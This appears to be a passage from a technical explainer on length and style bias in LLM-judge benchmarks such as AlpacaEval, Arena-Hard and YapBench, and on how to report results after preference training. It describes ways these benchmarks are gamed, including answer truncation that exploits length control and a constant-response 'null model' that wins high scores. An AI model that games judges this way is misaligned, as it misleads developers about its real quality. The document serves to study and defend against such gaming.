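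Someone could also exploit the method by cutting answers short. Dubois and colleagues cut each of GPT-4's answers to a few characters unless it was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly every loss then came with a very short answer, so the regression attributed the losses to length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Adding a small penalty on φ, which makes the regression explain results through the model term first, lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

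The length-balanced win rate, another way to control for length, did much worse on this test. The same trick raised it by 40.8 points. This measure gives equal weight to the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer and the win rate on prompts where it is shorter, so a few winning answers can make up half of the score.

### How much the control helps

To see how easily length could change a score, Dubois and colleagues had six models answer normally, as concisely as possible, and with as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates for the concise and detailed answers, in percent:

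| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Controlled: concise | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

The first row shows the baseline model compared with its own normal answers. Depending on one sentence in the prompt, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. After the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

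The correction worked less well for most of the other models. Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15.2 points to 12.1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew from 5.4 to 6.2. These figures slightly understate the benefit, because the correction also raised these models' scores. Asking for detail multiplied Claude 2.1's raw score by 2.7 and its controlled score by 1.7, which is an improvement but still a large effect. Some of the remaining effect may reflect quality, since a brief answer can leave out something the reader needed.

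The controlled scores also agreed better with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for this increase was 0.07, so it could be due to chance.

### Style control in Arena-Hard and the public arena

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, used a similar correction for Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult prompts that people had sent to Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, once in each order. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the results into scores. Style control adds features of the two answers to that model:

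$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(u_A - u_B + \sum_k w_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_{\text{length}} \propto \frac{|y_A| - |y_B|}{|y_A| + |y_B|}$$

Here *u* is a model's strength, *z_k* is the difference between the answers in feature *k*, and *w_k* is that feature's weight. The four features are length in tokens and the densities of Markdown headings, bold text and lists. Length had the largest effect.

The length feature measures the relative difference in length between two answers. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two cases alike, because both differ by 20 tokens.

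Arena-Hard also uses the same weights for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate φ for each. A single model with an odd pattern of lengths therefore has little influence on Arena-Hard's correction. But the correction can't adjust if extra length improves one model's answers and only pads another's.

Li and colleagues tested the correction by telling Llama 3.1 70B to explain things in as much detail as possible. Its uncorrected score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the normal one 41.7. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the detailed version's corrected score was 4.3 points below the normal one's. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the corrected scores through length or Markdown. But the experiment can't rule out that the correction subtracts too much, which would also lower the detailed versions' scores.

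Across models, the correlation between score and average answer length fell from 0.364 to 0.193. Zero isn't necessarily the right target, because better models may write longer answers.

In August 2024, Chatbot Arena applied the same idea to human votes by introducing a style-controlled version of its ranking. On difficult English prompts, Arena-Hard's rank correlation with that version was 0.949 when Arena-Hard did not control for style and 0.986 when it did. When both rankings adjust for style, the judge and the voters mostly agree about which models are better.

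Researchers still use length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and the attention-weighted DPO experiments from May 2026 report scores on both. However, the baseline answers in both benchmarks come from 2023 versions of GPT-4. A leading model of late 2026 should beat those answers on most prompts, which makes such models hard to tell apart. The benchmarks are better suited to comparing training runs on small open models, whose win rates are closer to 50%.

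### Matching the lengths instead

AdapAlpaca, the benchmark from Hu and colleagues, avoids the regression by changing the baseline answer. GPT-4 answered every AlpacaEval prompt five times, once in each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the GPT-4 answer from the same range, so a 250-word answer is compared with one of 200 to 400 words.

DPO's gain for the Tülu 2 models shrinks against length-matched answers, but most of it remains in absolute terms. The relative reduction is larger: DPO more than doubled all three models' win rates against the usual baseline answers, but raised them by 55% to 64% against length-matched ones.

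Hu and colleagues also asked people to compare three kinds of GPT-4 answers with the baseline. Two are the concise and detailed answers described earlier, and the third came from a prompt asking for detail, relevance and logic together. These are the win rates in percent:

| GPT-4's answers | People, usual baseline | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | People, matched lengths | Judge, matched lengths |
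|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

They point to the gaps of up to 24 points between the first two columns as a sign that length control doesn't match human preferences. That comparison seems unfair. Length control tries to remove the effect of length, including any effect it has on people, so its results should differ from people's choices when lengths differ.

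Length control is better compared with people's choices at matched lengths, where the gaps are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The last gap does look like over-correction, because people preferred those answers 58.9% of the time at similar lengths, yet they scored slightly below GPT-4's normal answers under length control.

This is still a rough check. AdapAlpaca adjusts the baseline to the model's length, while length control adjusts the model to the baseline's length, so the two could give different results even if both were accurate. The 200-word ranges are also wide, so a 60-word answer can be compared with a 190-word one.

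### Do judges still prefer filler?

These corrections are necessary only if newer judges still favor length. Soumik (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on two sets of answers in *Judging the Judges*. For the first set, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote 50 answers to add elaboration but no new facts, so an unbiased judge should call each original and its rewrite a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

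The second set tests whether judges notice missing text. It pairs each of 25 answers, averaging 485 words, with a copy that stops at the end of a sentence about 40% of the way through.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Same, with a more elaborate prompt | Chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
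| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer answers. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude are too close to zero to show a preference, because the standard error with 50 pairs is up to 0.14. The test is also imperfect because in 16 of the 50 pairs, the rewritten answer, which had the filler, was shorter than the original.

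The elaborate prompt asked the judge to reason step by step and score each answer on five criteria, and Soumik ran it with the answers in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but it also shifted Claude's and GPT-4o's preferences towards longer answers. A developer who chooses a judge prompt only for its agreement with people could therefore end up with more length bias.

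All five judges usually chose the complete answer over the truncated one. A judge that simply prefers long answers would do the same, so the result is most informative for Claude and GPT-4o. The cuts were also severe, so the test doesn't show whether a judge would notice that a program is missing only its last line, even though the program may not work without it.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports more favorable results, with length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench. Its measure differs from Soumik's, so the numbers aren't comparable, and the paper warns that its result may not hold for other tasks or instructions. Judges may well treat ordinary answers fairly and still favor deliberately padded ones.

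Since judges differ so much, developers should test the judge and prompt they plan to use together. A good design, from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), starts with pairs in which one response is known to be better, then pads the worse response in one version and the better response in another. If padding the worse response often makes it win, the judge favors length. If padding the better response often makes it lose, the judge penalizes wordiness. If both happen about equally often, the judge is probably just inconsistent.

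### Measuring excess length without a judge

For some prompts, everyone can agree on how long the answer should be. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected 304 of these into a benchmark called YapBench. There are 60 empty or unclear messages, which call for a short request to clarify, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. Each prompt has a reference answer that is as short as possible while still being correct and clear. A response's YapScore is the number of characters beyond that:

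$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\; \text{response length} - \text{reference length})$$

When the question is which planet is the largest in the solar system, the reference answer is "Jupiter", which has 7 characters. A model that answers in a 50-character sentence scores 43 (50 minus 7). The YapIndex is the average of the median scores in the three categories. GPT-5.2, for example, had median scores of 190 characters on unclear messages, 49.5 on factual questions and 21 on code, for a YapIndex of 86.8.

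Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, had the lowest YapIndex, at 22.7. Newer models tended to score higher, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could easily be chance. The benchmark launched in January 2026 with a leaderboard that its developers planned to keep updating.

YapBench is useful after preference training because it needs no judge. A developer can run the model on its prompts before and after training to see whether the model has become wordier. But the score ignores correctness, so a wrong answer such as "Saturn" would get a perfect 0. The benchmark also covers only prompts with very short answers, so a model could become wordier on essay questions without any change in its YapIndex.

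### What length control can't fix

Raw win rates can overstate a model's improvement, but length-controlled win rates can understate it because length control treats length as having no value of its own. Hu and colleagues' experiments suggest that judges often prefer longer answers because they contain more information. If a model's longer answers win because they include a necessary warning, the regression will attribute those wins to length and remove them.

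Length correction makes some results hard to interpret. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels did worse on length-controlled AlpacaEval than the one trained on delta-learning pairs, although their averages across 11 benchmarks were similar, at 62.9 and 63.4. The researchers thought the length correction was the likely reason, because the first model's answers were about 200 characters longer.

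Length alone shouldn't lower the score, though, because the correction is meant to remove the advantage of long answers, not to penalize them. If it works properly, two models that would do equally well at the same length get the same score, however long their actual answers are. The lower score therefore suggests that the longer answers were worse for their length, or that the regression over-corrected. Raw win rates would help explain the difference. If the wordier model also had a lower raw win rate, its answers were probably worse. If its raw win rate was the same or higher, some of its wins were probably due to length.

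A model can also score well through features unrelated to length. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred Markdown to plain text with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people judging 30 of the pairs chose the Markdown version only 57% of the time. Arena-Hard's style control adjusts for both formatting and length, while AlpacaEval's correction adjusts only for length.

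The most extreme example comes from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), whose "null model" gives the same response to every prompt. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Length control couldn't prevent this because the response didn't win through its length, so the regression attributed its wins to the strength of the model.

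The researchers designed that response to cheat, and ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce anything so blatant. A developer can still easily check for it by shuffling a model's answers so that each one goes with the wrong prompt, then running the judge again. A real model's win rate should fall sharply, while the null model's would stay the same.

### What to report

No single number can show whether preference training improved a model or only made it wordier, so a developer should report several together. Here are invented results for a model before and after DPO:

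| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 20% | 27% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 20% | 22% |
| Median answer length (tokens) | 300 | 340 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 310 | 480 |
| Answers that reached the 4,096-token limit | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| Math problems solved | 61% | 60% |

The raw win rate rose by 7 points and the length-controlled win rate by 2. With 805 prompts, as in AlpacaEval, a 2-point gain could be due to chance. Most of the raw gain seems to have come with longer responses, so a developer who reported only the raw figure would probably overstate the improvement.

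The average length went up much more than the median because most answers are only slightly longer, but a few never stop. If 3.8% of answers run to 4,096 tokens, they alone add about 156 tokens to the average. These answers need a different fix from padding, and the developer should look at the stopping problem first, including how truncation affected the EOS token in the training pairs.

Length control can hide a model's failure to finish answers within the length limit. Answers that run to the limit are very long and usually lose, so the regression estimates that length hurts this model. Setting the length difference to zero then removes part of the penalty for those answers, which may make the controlled win rate look better than it should. Developers can reveal the failure by reporting both the share of answers that reach the limit and the limit itself.

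Response lengths and how often responses hit the length limit are worth reporting by domain, since a length increase that is reasonable for proofs may be padding in chat. The prompts should match real use and include some that need only a short answer, like those in YapBench.

Tasks with checkable answers, such as math, code and precise instructions, don't depend on a judge's taste. Padding can't make a wrong answer right, so the flat math score in the table is a reason to doubt that the model became more capable. But these tasks can't measure whether an explanation is clear or advice is helpful. To measure that, the developer can ask people to compare a few hundred answers of similar length from the two models, without telling them which model wrote which.
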